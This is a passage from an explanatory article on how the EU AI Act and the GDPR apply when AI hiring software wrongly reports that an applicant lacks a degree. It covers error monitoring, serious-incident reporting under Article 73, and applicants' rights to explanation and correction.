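Suppose an employer rechecks 200 rejections and finds 12 false reports, eight of which overlooked a foreign qualification. Sorting the errors by failure type makes this pattern visible. The estimate for foreign qualifications is 4% of rejections, with a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so one employer's sample is weak evidence of whether an update has helped. Failure types also let the provider combine results from many employers, if they all apply the same list in the same way.

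Attribution can't produce these counts, but it helps once the pattern is known. The provider could replace the degree titles in the affected CVs, one at a time, and see which ones the model fails to recognise. If the failures all involve Polish titles, adding a list of equivalent degrees to the prompt might be enough. If the model also misses degrees with English titles, the cause must be something else, perhaps the layout of the CVs. These tests require the CVs, and the employer can't give the provider applicants' personal data without a legal basis. Using invented CVs with the same wording would avoid some of that difficulty.

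The Act doesn't specify which errors to count. The original version required a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council wanted to let providers fit the monitoring to their own organisations. This flexibility may make it hard to compare the errors of two competing hiring systems.

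### When a mistake becomes a serious incident

Under Article 73, providers have to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is a fault in an AI system that directly or indirectly causes serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or infringes laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has to report the incident within 15 days after it or the deployer learns of it.

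The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, so the false report about Marta would probably count. That alone doesn't make it a serious incident. For fundamental rights, the draft limits reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

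Overlooking one applicant's degree would almost certainly fall below that threshold. A system that rejected most applicants with Polish degrees would be a harder case, because it would sort people by where they studied rather than by ethnicity, but most of those it harmed would be Polish. Neither kind of explanation can establish whether this infringes anti-discrimination law, because that is a legal question.

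Both kinds of explanation could still supply evidence. Failure-type descriptions would show how many qualified applicants the software had wrongly marked as unqualified and which degrees they held. Attribution could help separate the effect of the degree's title from the effect of the applicant's name. The single test on Marta's CV suggests that her name didn't matter. But a name that has little influence on one report could still affect borderline cases, so the provider would need to repeat the test on many pairs of CVs that differ only in the name.

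Article 73 also refers to a causal link between the AI system and the incident, which is different from the cause that attribution measures. Under the draft guidance, this link exists if the harm would not have occurred, or would probably not have occurred, without the malfunction. For Marta, the question is whether the recruiter would have invited her to an interview if the software had reported her degree correctly. The answer depends on the other applicants and on how the recruiter used the reports, so the provider needs the employer's hiring records. The draft includes indirect harm of this kind, and one of its examples is a hiring organisation that considers only the candidates who pass the software's first check.

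Time limits favour the explanation that is quicker to produce. The limit falls to ten days if someone has died, and to two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement can be the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three EU countries at once, which might include a provider selling faulty hiring software across Europe. The Act allows an incomplete first report, so a failure-type description with an estimate of how many people were affected would be a reasonable start, and the provider could add its findings about the cause later.

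After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as possible alterations. Running edited CVs through an unchanged copy of the software should therefore be permitted, but rewriting the live system's prompt to include foreign degrees might not be, so the provider should tell the authorities before doing that and keep the old version.

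The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission didn't open a consultation on the draft until late September. The consultation also covered a draft report form and ran until 7 November, according to the Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025). The form has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data on the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Providers can use both drafts to prepare, but the final versions may differ.

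### What the applicant can ask for

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and other laws can add further exceptions.

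When Marta asks for her explanation, the employer probably doesn't know it made a mistake, so it has no failure-type description to give her. But it can tell her that the job required a bachelor's degree, that the software reported she had none, and that the recruiter relied on this report. Marta can then point to her licencjat and supply the failure-type description herself. So an explanation of an ordinary decision should also give the standard and the evidence, even if nobody suspects an error.

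A score of −0.2 for the line with her degree would be much less helpful. She might even conclude from it that the employer had considered the degree and found it insufficient. The scores also don't show the recruiter's part in the decision. To explain the role of the system, the employer would have to say whether anyone read her CV and whether the recruiter could overrule the report.

The article doesn't mention a right to have the decision changed. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Recital 171 of the Act similarly describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights, but recitals only help to interpret a law.

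Data protection law is more explicit on this point because of a February 2025 judgment. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

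The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm, and a complex formula wouldn't be a sufficient explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

The third row of the table for Marta's CV is this kind of information. The employer could write, "If your CV had said 'bachelor's degree' instead of 'licencjat', the software would probably have reported that you met the requirement." An applicant can understand and use this form of attribution. The employer should repeat the test several times before sending such a letter. The letter should also say that a licencjat is a bachelor's degree, or Marta might think she had described her education incorrectly.

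The ruling concerned credit, so applying it to hiring requires some interpretation. This part of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. But as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court had already ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a company "draws strongly" on it. A recruiter who rejects everyone marked "not met" without opening their CVs seems to be in a similar position. If the recruiter reads each CV and makes an independent judgement, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 could apply instead.

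Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Its practical effect is therefore likely to be limited, according to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme. In hiring, the effect will depend partly on how often recruiters really check the software's output.

An employer can't withhold information just by calling it a trade secret. It has to refer the matter to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). An employer that rents the software may not have the information, but it can still test edited CVs if the provider allows it.

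The GDPR also gives Marta the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. She needs to show only the false statement and proof of her degree, not why the model made the mistake. Correcting the record won't necessarily reverse the rejection, but it could prevent the same false report from counting against her if she applies to the company again.
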